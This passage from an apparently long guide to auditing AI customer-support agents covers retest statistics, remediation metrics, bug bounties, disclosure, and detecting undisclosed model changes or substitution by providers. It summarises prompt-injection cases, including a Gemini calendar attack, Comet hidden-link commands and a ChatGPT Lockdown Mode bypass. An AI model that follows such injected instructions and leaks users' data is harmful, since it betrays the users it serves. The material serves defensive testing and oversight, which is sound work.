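The forged letter worked in four of 40 attempts, or 10%. Even if the fix did nothing, a colleague who retried the attack ten times would see it fail every time with a probability of 0.9^10, or 35%. The colleague needs 29 failures in a row, each in a new conversation, to bring that probability just under 5%, which testers call 95% confidence that the fix had some effect.

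In general, if an attack worked with probability p before the fix, the tester needs the smallest n for which:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

| Success rate before the fix | Clean retries needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |

Attacks that rarely succeed therefore need the most retries. The firm also has only a rough estimate of the original success rate. Four successes in 40 attempts are consistent with a true rate as low as about 3%, so a cautious tester would run 99 retries instead of 29.

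Even then, the result rules out only a fix that did nothing. If the new filter halved the success rate to 5%, the chance of 29 clean retries would be 0.95^29, or 23%. To show that the remaining rate is below a chosen limit, the firm has to base the number of retries on that limit instead of the old rate.

The retest also has to include new attacks. Shi and colleagues tested 1,799 prompts containing attacks designed for Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time against that model but only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks. The researchers then let their automated attackers adapt to Gemini 2.5. In a test where the attacker tried to extract a passport number through a calendar tool, the most successful method, TAP, worked 94.6% of the time, compared with 100% against Gemini 2.0.

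Google's training had included an email tool but not the calendar tool. TAP's success rate on the email tool fell from 99.8% to 53.6%, so the training helped more with the tool it had included. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the new model's resistance without the adaptive tests.

Adding another safeguard helped much more. When the researchers placed a warning after the retrieved text, telling the model not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate on the calendar test fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. However, such a warning could stop users from sharing their own data with people they trust, and the researchers suspect that it works less well against multi-step attacks.

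### Four measures of remediation

The bank will not want to read every record, so the firm can summarise them with a few measures.

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to remediate | Days from the report to a successful retest | Leaves out findings that are still open |
| Backlog age | Days each open finding has been open, given as a median and a maximum | Falls if the firm accepts old risks instead of fixing them |
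| Recurrence rate | Share of closed findings that work again within a set period, such as 90 days | Stays low if nobody retests |
| Share of risks accepted | Findings closed without a fix, divided by all closed findings | Stays low if the firm leaves difficult findings open |

The firm should define in writing what counts as a recurrence before it has a result to report. According to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*, Brave found in October 2025 that an attacker could also inject instructions through Comet's screenshot feature. Perplexity could call this a new finding because the route was new, or a recurrence because the browser again followed instructions from an untrusted source.

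Companies will most want to advertise their time to remediate. Suppose the support firm has had ten findings and closed six of them after 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 10 days, an average of five days. The other four have each been open for 60 days. The five-day average is correct for the closed findings, but it gives the bank a poor idea of how long the next fix will take. Including the ages of the open findings raises the average to 27 days, which is still too low because those four have yet to be fixed.

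A survival curve avoids this problem by showing the estimated share of findings still open after each number of days. In the usual version, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, the share starts at 100%. On each day when the firm closes something, one multiplies the share by:

1 − (findings closed that day / findings still open just before)

For the ten findings, the curve falls to 90% on day 2, reaches 40% on day 10, and stays there until day 60. The bank can see that the firm fixes half its findings within six days and then seems to stop making progress.

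The method is most useful when some findings are recent. Suppose two more arrived seven days ago and are still open. Nobody knows whether they will be open on day 10, so the calculation counts them up to day 7 and then leaves them out. After day 6, seven of the 12 findings are open, or 58%. On day 10 the firm closes one of the five that remain in the calculation, so the share falls to 58% × 4/5, or 47%.

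This assumes that the recent findings will close about as quickly as the others did. That isn't true of accepted risks, which the firm has decided not to fix. The firm should count them as open on the curve. Otherwise, it could improve its results by giving up on the hardest problems.

### Deadlines and downgraded severities

Suppose the firm's policy allows 30 days to fix a high-severity finding and 90 days for a medium one. On day 29 the filter still isn't ready. If the owner changes the severity to medium, the owner gets 60 more days, and the firm's report to the bank still shows every deadline met.

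Some downgrades are justified, because engineers learn more about a weakness as they work on it. Initial ratings can also be too low. CAISI, for example, first underrated the ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities. Companies and researchers may also disagree. PPC Land describes reports about an attack in which a link carries hidden commands that make Comet send a user's data to an attacker. Perplexity allegedly replied that it saw "no security impact" and marked the reports as not applicable.

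A reviewer can check whether downgrades cluster suspiciously just before the deadline. Suppose the firm had 40 high-severity findings in a year and downgraded 12 of them, nine in the three days before the deadline. If the downgrades had been spread evenly over the 30 days, only about one would have fallen in those three days. The reviewer should then read the reasons for those nine and compare them with the attack results.

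To discourage engineers from downgrading a weakness just to gain time, the firm can keep the original deadline after a downgrade unless someone outside the product team approves a new one. It should also let engineers request extensions openly, with a stated reason, because an engineer who can ask for two more weeks has less need to downgrade the weakness.

The bank can also check the firm's record against outside researchers' own emails and dates, which the firm can't edit. A reviewer can sample closed findings, as auditors do, and repeat the attacks on the live agent. If outsiders report most of the serious findings, the firm's own testing is probably weak. A short list of findings is harder to interpret, since it could come from a secure product or from a firm that did little testing.

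### Bug bounties

Companies encourage outside reports by paying for them. OpenAI (2026) announced a safety bug bounty on 25 March 2026, inviting reports of attacks that hijack an agent through third-party text. The attack must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns for some kinds.

Under the 50% rule, OpenAI doesn't have to investigate flukes, and it needs only five clean retries to check a fix for an attack that meets the threshold. But the rule excludes attacks like the forged letter, which could do a lot of harm at scale. An attacker who sent a malicious email to 1,000 agents with a success rate of 10% would hijack about 100 of them. Attacks can also be cheap to develop. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 developing a highly successful one against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0.

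Google started a dedicated AI bounty programme in October 2025. According to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* (2026), it paid $890,000 for AI-related flaws that year, including $400,000 for 70 valid reports from a single event. These totals don't show how many flaws Google fixed. An earlier Google post, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, gives a better indication. In the first year of its AI bug bounties, Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products, and about one in six led a product team to make a change, a rate similar to that of its wider bounty programme.

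Confidentiality can limit what customers learn from a bug bounty. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak (one that works across many topics) against an unreleased safeguard. Testing before release gives a company time to fix weaknesses before attackers can use them. However, participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* must sign a non-disclosure agreement, so customers have to rely mainly on Anthropic's account of what participants found.

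### Coordinated disclosure and shared identifiers

In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the affected companies first and gives them time to prepare a fix before publishing. This is difficult when one attack works on several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, so a finder who wants to warn every company has to fill in a separate form for each. The forms have between seven and 53 fields. Only three of the 12 reporting systems allow anonymous reports, and many AI researchers did not know which reporting systems existed.

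Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and built FLARE-AI, a common form for reporting AI flaws. As Longpre and others proposed in 2025, the form accepts every kind of flaw, including those that involve no attacker. Six fields are required, and further questions depend on earlier answers. FLARE-AI then produces a machine-readable report, which the finder can download or send to several developers, databases and security agencies at once. It does not store reports centrally by default, because a collection of unfixed weaknesses would be a target for attackers. Nobody has yet measured whether the form increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

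*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would pass reports to subscribers by subject. Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, for example, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity. The paper also proposes legal protection (safe harbour) for researchers who test systems in good faith and follow agreed rules.

Companies also need a way to tell whether two reports concern the same flaw. For ordinary software they use Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each flaw its own number. A related list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), names types of flaw. A researcher at the security firm Praetorian submitted the CWE entry for prompt injection in June 2024, according to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. The Amazon flaw has both a CVE number and this CWE type, so customers can look up which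 versions it affects.

The rules for AI products are less settled. Minutes of the CVE Board describe a draft playbook on when a flaw in an AI product, such as a prompt injection, should get a CVE number. The working group that wrote it emphasised that most problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. Much of the programme's other work on AI concerns flaws that AI tools find in ordinary software. CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) record that more than 700 people registered for its forum on that subject in July 2026. One expert quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) expected about 70,000 new CVEs in 2026, up from about 48,000 in 2025.

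A CVE record is most useful when customers can check which version they have and install a newer one, which they can't do with a service that runs on the provider's machines. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers at Check Point had used pop-up windows to get around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, a setting that restricts outside connections to protect sensitive data. OpenAI fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. For such a flaw, the provider would have to publish the date of the fix and a version label that customers could compare with the service they were using.

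## Recording versions and detecting undisclosed model changes

When a provider updates a model on its own servers, the product changes for customers who are already using it. The bank can't interpret a test result unless it knows which system version the firm tested and whether that version is still running. Suppose the firm reports an attack success rate of 1.5% for June, but it edited the system prompt on 10 June and the model provider updated its serving software on 20 June. The figure could describe any of three versions, or a mixture of them.

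An undisclosed change is one that a provider has made to a served model or system without announcing it to those who rely on it. A firm that relies on the model or system can record its own changes as it makes them, but it needs announcements or outside tests to learn of the provider's changes.

### What a version record contains

| Part | What the firm should record |
|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the weights, or the provider's snapshot name |
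| System prompt | Full text and its hash |
| Filters | Version, settings and thresholds |
| Tools | Code version, permissions and limits, such as the largest refund |
| Data sources | Name of each source and date of its latest update |
| Serving software | Name, version and settings, as far as the provider discloses them |
| Approval | Who approved the version, and which test results they had seen |
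| Dates | When the version went into service and when it left |

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, and finding two files with the same hash is practically impossible. If the firm gives the bank a hash of its system prompt in March and another in June, the bank can tell, without reading the prompt, whether it changed. The bank still has to trust that the firm hashed the prompt it was really using.

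The firm can also hash the whole record and use the hash as a version label, which its software attaches to every test result and conversation. Each conversation needs a label because servers can run different configurations during an update. If a customer complains about an answer from 2.05 pm on 20 June, the firm can look up which version produced it and which tests that version had passed.

A hash of the weights would miss many important changes, including those to the system prompt and the serving infrastructure. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases from 2025. On three occasions, a modified system prompt shaped the answers that xAI's chatbot Grok gave users on the social network X. xAI blamed rogue employees or bad updates. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure also made Claude's answers worse. At the peak they affected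 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and they went unnoticed for weeks.

### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, so that a customer who hears about a flaw in one component can tell whether the program contains that component. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) issued voluntary guidelines in May on what such a list should include for an AI system. Cybersecurity agencies from the seven countries wrote them with the European Commission.

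They divide the information into seven groups, covering the list itself, the system as a whole, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance. The system entries include a version, the date of the latest update and a description of how data moves between components and outside services. The model entries include a name, version, producer, date and hash. If a producer does not supply a version, whoever writes the list should mark it as unknown. The support firm would probably have to leave the model's hash blank, which would at least show the bank what the firm does not know.

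The author should also sign the list digitally. A valid signature shows who signed the list and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that the list is accurate. The system and model entries have no separate field for a system prompt, so the firm should add that field.

In July, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which covers what a list of an ordinary program's components should contain. ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian government's cyber security centre, notes that AI systems and cloud-hosted software may need further elements. The support agent is an AI system hosted in the cloud. A company that installs a program keeps the listed version until it installs another, but the model behind a hosted service can change an hour after the provider issues the list.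 The bank's contract should therefore require a new list with every change.

### Pinned snapshots and moving aliases

A pinned snapshot is a model name that the provider intends to keep for one fixed model. It often includes a date, as in OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06. A moving alias is a name that the provider redirects to newer models as it releases them, such as one ending in "latest".

With an alias, the firm gets improvements automatically but can't choose when its old test results stop applying. A pinned snapshot lets the firm test the new model beside the old one and switch when the results are good enough. The firm should use a pinned snapshot for the bank's agent. It should also set a date for considering each new release, because the provider may put some security improvements only into newer models.

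Even a specific model name does not guarantee that the same model will keep answering. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Together AI announced the change in its public changelog, but a customer's program would have kept sending requests to the old name and receiving answers, so anyone who did not read the changelog could have missed the switch. The firm should have someone read the provider's changelog, and should ask whether pinning the model name also fixes the provider's filters and serving software.

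### The two-sample problem

A language model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so a customer has to compare many of them to detect a change. Statisticians call this a two-sample problem. The customer takes one set of answers from a reference and another from the service, then tests whether both come from the same probability distribution. The reference can be a trusted copy of the model, or the same service at an earlier date.

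Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to this problem. Let P be the distribution of answers from the reference and Q the distribution from the service. Then:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 × E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two answers from the reference to the same prompt, q and q′ are two answers from the service, and E means the average. The function k measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues got the best results by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token, which is a word or piece of a word. When a service returned only text, they compared characters instead.

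Suppose that, after scaling, the average similarity is 0.30 between two reference answers, 0.30 between two answers from the service, and 0.22 between a reference answer and a service answer. The MMD is then 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.22 = 0.16. If both sets came from the same distribution, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

To find out whether 0.16 could be due to chance, the tester can use a permutation test. A program repeatedly mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two groups and calculates the MMD. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as high as 0.16, the tester concludes that the two sets probably differ.

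With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been quantized or watermarked. Quantizing stores a model's weights less precisely to reduce memory use and computing costs, and watermarking adds a hidden statistical pattern to its output. The test also usually detected fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, even after one pass through 1,000 examples.

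In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. An endpoint is an address to which a program sends requests for a particular model. Eleven of the 31 gave answers that differed significantly from those of the weights Meta had published, and some differed as much as a different model would. Only two of the companies had disclosed optimisations that would alter the answers. Each audit cost less than $1. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, and the paper includes a disclosure that Liang, a co-author, co-founded that company.

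These results are over two years old and do not describe the same companies today. They also do not establish why an endpoint differed. A company might have quantized the model or implemented a setting incorrectly.

### The rank-based uniformity test

MMD needs several answers to each prompt, and a provider may notice the repetition. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that sends each prompt to the service only once. The tester needs a trusted local copy of the model, so the test works only for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. It has five steps:

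1. Send 100 ordinary prompts to the service and collect one answer to each.
2. Generate 100 answers to each prompt with the local copy, using the same settings.
3. Score every answer by how unusual its words are. At each position, the local copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer.
4. For each prompt, calculate the share of local answers that score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random. If 93 of the 100 score lower, the service's answer has a rank of 0.93.
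5. Check whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly between zero and one, as they should be if the service runs the same model.

For the last step, Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér–von Mises statistic. With n ranks in ascending order, r₁ to rₙ, it is:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

The sum runs over i from 1 to n, and each term compares a rank with the position it would have if the ranks were evenly spread. Suppose the service's answers are never among the most ordinary fifth, so the ranks run from 0.2 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. With 100 prompts, ω² is then about 1.3. Chance alone produces a value above roughly 0.46 only 5% of the time, so the tester would conclude that the service differs from the local copy.

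The researchers measured detection power by varying the share of answers that came from an altered model between 0 and 100% and averaging the power over that range. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 for models with a hidden system prompt that encouraged harmful answers, and 0.39 to 0.64 for models quantized to 4 bits per weight. For 8-bit versions it was at most 0.13, and MMD did little better. The test is therefore much more useful for finding a hidden jailbreak prompt than mild quantization done to save money.

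Zhu and colleagues also tested four live services and found significant differences at two, both offering Llama-3.2-3B. At a third, which the rank-based test did not flag, MMD raised an alarm every time because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. Restoring the space lowered MMD's detection rate to 21%.

### Log-probability tracking

Before a model chooses a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could produce. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest few probabilities (log-probabilities) with each answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these to detect model changes with very short requests.

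One program for detecting model changes sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output. It records the log-probabilities of the candidate tokens, repeats the request many times and averages the values for each candidate. It later repeats the process and compares the averages. Suppose the average for "Hello" was −0.20 in May and −0.35 in June, and the average for "Hi" was −2.0 and then −1.6. The absolute differences are 0.15 and 0.40, and their mean, 0.275, is the test statistic. A permutation test is then used to check whether this exceeds the usual variation, which occurs because other customers' requests and differences between machines slightly affect the calculations.

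To compare their method with others, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange. It consists of 58 altered versions of a given model, with changes ranging from tiny to large. They made some versions by fine-tuning the model for 1 to 512 steps, with one example per step, and others by deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them.

The performance score is the chance that comparing the original model with an altered one gives a higher statistic than comparing the original with itself, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across five models, log-probability tracking scored 0.915 and Model Equality Testing 0.670. Log-probability tracking could detect even one step of ordinary fine-tuning. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, hourly measurements with it would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

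All the methods had trouble detecting changes made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that changes the model much less per step. The method also needs providers to return log-probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

The researchers monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a customer using one endpoint would experience a change about every 14 months. Rates varied widely by provider. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no suspected changes, while Fireworks had 2.2 per endpoint per year. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models.

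Nobody has confirmed what these changes were. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to share details, although one of those two, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. The researchers set a strict threshold for reporting a change, so most of the 37 detected changes are probably real, but some may have been trivial. In one case, the names of the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to how the software splits text.

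### Border inputs

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues developed a method for services that return only text. It relies on border inputs, their term for prompts where the top two candidates for the next token are almost equally likely. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the most likely token, but on a border input, tiny variations in the calculation can change which one it chooses.

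A small change to the model usually breaks a tie between two equally likely first tokens. Suppose a prompt makes the model begin with "The" half the time and "A" half the time. If an update makes "The" slightly more likely, the model will choose it nearly every time at a low enough temperature. The paper proves that, as the temperature approaches zero, the test's sensitivity to almost any small change in the weights increases without limit if there is an exact tie and falls to zero if there isn't.

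To find border inputs, a program sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one first token. It samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference. Each later check sends the five prompts three times each, for 15 requests in total. One prompt would not be enough, because even if two first tokens remained equally likely, all three answers would begin with the same token a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%.

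On a version of TinyChange with nine models, the method scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The best competing text-only method cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. The researchers found border inputs for 78% of the 131 live endpoints they surveyed.

They then monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One was Together AI's replacement of the Mistral model, which the provider had independently confirmed. The researchers suspect a similar replacement on two others, which offered the same DeepSeek model at other companies. The rate of change was much higher than in the log-probability study, but the sample was small and consisted mostly of cheap endpoints.

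In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, a summary of both projects, Chauvin argues that small changes are acceptable if providers disclose them, so that customers can check whether their own uses are affected. This is a reasonable standard for the support firm's contract with its provider.

### Stability Monitor

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that sends 800 short requests every few hours, using the same prompts for every endpoint. It converts the first token of each answer into a list of numbers that represents the token's meaning. It compares the results with a baseline and adds up the evidence over successive checks, which limits the false alarms that come from repeated testing.

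The researchers tested it on a model they hosted. They replaced the model with one from another family, upgraded it, quantized it and changed its serving software. Each change triggered an alert at the next hourly check. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect. There were no false alarms, but this was a small trial of the researchers' own system.

They also monitored one model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, at several providers in November 2025. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, never triggered an alert, but almost every check at DeepInfra did. DeepInfra was probably not replacing the model every few hours. If a provider sends requests to machines with different hardware or software, the answers can keep shifting without any deliberate update.

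In December the system reported a change at another provider, Parasail. The company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed, so the alert was correct, but the cause was routine maintenance.

| Method | What the tester needs | Requests per check | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text, and answers from a reference | About 250 | Does the service match the reference? |
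| Rank-based uniformity test | Text, and a local copy of the model | 100 | Is this the advertised model? |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | About 10 | Has the service changed? |
| Border inputs | Text at temperature zero | 15, after a search for suitable prompts | Has the service changed? |
| Stability Monitor | Text | 800 | Has the service changed? |

The support firm should track log-probabilities if its provider returns them, and use border inputs if not. Either method is cheap enough to run every hour. The bank can't use these methods through the agent's chat window, because the firm controls the temperature and adds its own system prompt to every request. The bank should instead ask the firm for its model-change alerts along with the nightly attack results.

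### Dishonest providers

Most of these tests work best against a provider that is careless or secretive but not trying to defeat them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a provider replaces a model with a cheaper one and tries to hide it.

Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style distinguished quantized models from the originals with only about 50% accuracy. General ability tests were not much better. Qwen2-72B scored 82.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its quantized version scored 82.0%. Asking the model for its name also failed, because a system prompt could usually make it give another model's name. When a quantized model wrote only 20% of the answers, the MMD test raised an alarm about as often as it would by chance.

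Log-probabilities gave a stronger signal, but they varied between machines, and a provider can stop returning them. A later abstract of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable". The paper recommends protected hardware, which can prove what software it is running, as a stronger remedy. More generally, a provider that recognises a test can treat it differently, so the results no longer describe what customers receive.

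Some sellers appear to misrepresent their models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to offer official models in places where the developers do not. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. An audit of three of the services found answers that differed from those of the official models, and some endpoints showed signs of running a different model from the one advertised. Using these services is riskier than contracting directly with a model's developer, but the support firm might use one unknowingly if it buys access through a reseller.

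Newer methods overcome some of these problems. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. This is difficult mainly because honest providers also use different settings. The method relies on the fact that a setting such as temperature affects all the answers, while a substitute model makes only some of them unusual.

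The program uses a local copy of the advertised model to score how improbable the words in each answer are, compared with text the copy would generate itself. It finds the temperature at which the scores center on zero, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings. It then counts the answers that still score more than three standard deviations above normal. The limit on this count comes from local tests of the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. In the main experiments, the limit was between five and eight out of 200 answers.

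The researchers tested the method on 26 endpoints they had classified as honest, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each. They then mixed in real answers from cheaper models. When 10% of the answers were substituted, the method detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The researchers also adjusted the rank-based test and MMD to tolerate the same honest variation as their method, and neither detected substitution at this rate in any setting where they were compared.

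The method is much weaker when the substitute closely resembles the advertised model. In one setting, the developer served the previous release of the same model, and the method detected the substitution at most 7% of the time. The method also flagged an endpoint in 79% to 99% of audits because the provider openly added its own system prompt. The added prompt does change the system version, but it isn't evidence of a cheaper model.

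*AgentProv* (2026) avoids much of the trouble with system prompts by examining which tools a model chooses. Small changes to a prompt often alter the wording of an answer but rarely alter whether the model, for example, looks up a record or opens a ticket. The method distinguished the models in all 630 pairs it compared. It would suit the support agent well because the agent's tool choices matter more to the bank than its phrasing. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares a reseller with a trusted endpoint for the same model, so the tester does not need the weights.

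These results show that "fundamentally unreliable" is too strong a description of software tests in general. For many open-weight models, a customer can now detect substitution that affects a fairly small share of answers, for less than $0.16 in request fees and a few minutes of computing. But the tests are still fundamentally unreliable when the provider can identify them. Outsiders also have no independent reference for a closed model that only its developer serves, so they can detect that the service has changed since May, but not whether it was the advertised model in May.

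### What to retest after an alert

An alert shows that the answers have changed, which doesn't necessarily mean the system has become less secure. The provider may have moved to new hardware, as Parasail did, or installed a model that resists attacks better.

The opposite mistake, missing a change that weakens security, is more dangerous. If the provider accidentally switches off a separate filter that blocks prompt injections, the model's weights and settings stay the same. The model responds to the prompt "x" as before, so log-probability tracking detects no change, but an attacker who hides instructions in a complaint may now succeed. A LoRA update can also weaken a model's defences while being too small for these methods to detect reliably.

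When the firm gets an alert, it should first repeat the check and look in its own version record for a change that could explain the alert. It should also ask the provider what changed, but start testing the agent without waiting for a reply.

| Test, in order | Result that should concern the firm |
|---|---|
| Ask for a stranger's record and for a refund above the limit | The tools allow either request |
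| Run the 400 attacks in the nightly suite, with the forged letter | More attacks succeed than before the alert |
| Hide instructions in customer messages and retrieved documents | The agent follows them |
| Send 200 genuine enquiries | The agent refuses more of them |
| Run fresh automated attacks | They find a method that the suite lacks |

The tool tests come first because they take minutes and cover the most serious losses. The firm could switch off refunds until the agent has passed the first three tests. If the old snapshot is still available, the firm should run the same attacks on both versions.

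If the firm's grader runs on a model from the same provider, the update may have changed how the grader marks transcripts. The firm should recheck the grader against its labelled transcripts before comparing the new success rate with the old one.

If the provider confirms that it has installed a new model, the firm should bring its human testers back before the next quarterly test, even if the nightly suite finds nothing. The firm should also keep running the suite on nights without an alert, since it may be the only check that would reveal a missing filter.

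## Cryptographic and hardware methods for checking records

The support firm can compare a service's answers over time and discover that its provider has changed a model, but such comparisons don't help the bank check the firm's own records. If the firm reports that six of 400 attacks succeeded in March, the bank may want to know whether anyone has edited that figure since, who built the agent, and whether the test ran on that agent. The bank may also want proof about the provider's model, which the provider won't let it inspect.

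### Has anyone altered the record?

Hashes can reveal changes to a test report as well as to a system prompt, if the firm sends the bank the report's hash on the day it finishes the report. The bank has to keep its own copy of the hash, because anyone who edits a report can also replace a hash stored beside it.

A digital signature also identifies the signer. The firm keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Its software signs the report's hash with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The firm can't later deny signing the report, but it could sign a second version and put a March date on it.

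A trusted timestamp prevents this kind of backdating. The firm sends the hash to a time-stamping authority, which adds the time from its own clock and signs both. The authority never sees the report. If an engineer downgrades a finding on day 29, the firm can't obtain a timestamp from day 3 for the changed report. A timestamp shows only that a record existed by a certain time, so the firm could still write down a bad result in March and wait until May to have it stamped.

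### A worked Merkle tree

The firm could still delete a signed and timestamped report. An append-only log makes deletions and changes detectable. Such logs usually rely on a Merkle tree, in which a program hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains.

Suppose the log contains four nights of test results. To keep the arithmetic simple, each hash here has only two digits. The rule for combining a pair is to add three times the left hash to seven times the right hash and keep the last two digits.

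| Entry | Its hash | Hash of the pair | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night 1 | 12 | 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, so 51 | 3 × 51 + 7 × 31 = 370, so 70 |
| Night 2 | 45 | | |
| Night 3 | 83 | 3 × 83 + 7 × 26 = 431, so 31 | |
| Night 4 | 26 | | |

The firm gives the bank the root, 70. When the bank later asks for the result from night 3, the firm sends it with an inclusion proof made up of the hashes 26 and 51. The bank hashes the result and gets 83. It combines 83 with 26 to get 31, then combines 51 with 31 to get 70. The bank now knows, without seeing the other nights' results, that this result was in the log when it received the root. If the firm had edited the result so that its hash became 84, the bank would have calculated a root of 91 instead of 70.

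An inclusion proof stays short as the log grows. For a log with a million entries, it contains about 20 hashes. Real hashes are typically 64 characters long. If they had only two digits, a forger could find a second entry with the same hash in about 100 tries.

The bank can also check that the firm has only added to the log. Suppose the firm adds four more nights, whose combined hash is 09. The new root is 3 × 70 + 7 × 9 = 273, or 73 when only the last two digits are kept. The firm sends the bank 09, and the bank confirms that combining it with the old root gives 73. The records of the first four nights must therefore still be in the log, unchanged.

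A dishonest firm could keep two logs and show one root to the bank and another to an auditor. To catch this, the bank and the auditor have to compare roots or ask an independent witness to sign each one. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to expose certificates issued without the website owner's permission, so the technique is inexpensive and well tested.

### Who produced the model, and how?

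To sign a model, a developer's software hashes each of the model's files, lists the hashes and signs the list. Anyone who downloads the model can repeat the hashing and see whether someone has swapped or damaged a file. The difficulty is protecting the private key, because anyone who steals it can sign anything in the developer's name.

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, lets developers sign models without keeping long-lived keys. The developer signs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links a temporary key to that account. Sigstore's software signs the model, records the signature in a public Merkle-tree log and discards the key. The developer can watch the log for signatures it did not make. Users have to trust the account provider and Sigstore's certificate service.

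A signature identifies who signed a finished product but not the steps that produced it. A framework called in-toto records those steps. The project's owner lists the steps and who may carry out each one, and whoever performs a step signs the hashes of the files that went in and came out. For the support agent, an engineer might approve the filter's code, a server package it, a tester run the 400 attacks and a manager release it. If someone changed the filter after the test, the released file's hash would not match the tested file's hash.

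Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) grades how hard it is to forge the record of a build, the step in which a server turns source code into a finished program. Level 1 requires a record of the build. At Level 2, a hosted build service must sign it. At Level 3, the service must also isolate each build and prevent the build's instructions from accessing the signing key, so the software firm's engineers can't easily fake the record.

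These tools come from ordinary software, where an outsider can often repeat a build, but few outsiders could afford to repeat the training of a large model. Even an accurate training record can describe a poisoned dataset. A bigger problem for the bank is that the provider hosts the model, so a valid signature on a weights file does not show that the provider's servers are using that file.

### Did the test run on this model?

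A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated area of a computer in which the processor encrypts the memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The processor can also produce a hardware attestation, a signed message that identifies the software it is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how an outsider uses one:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
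2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control to it.
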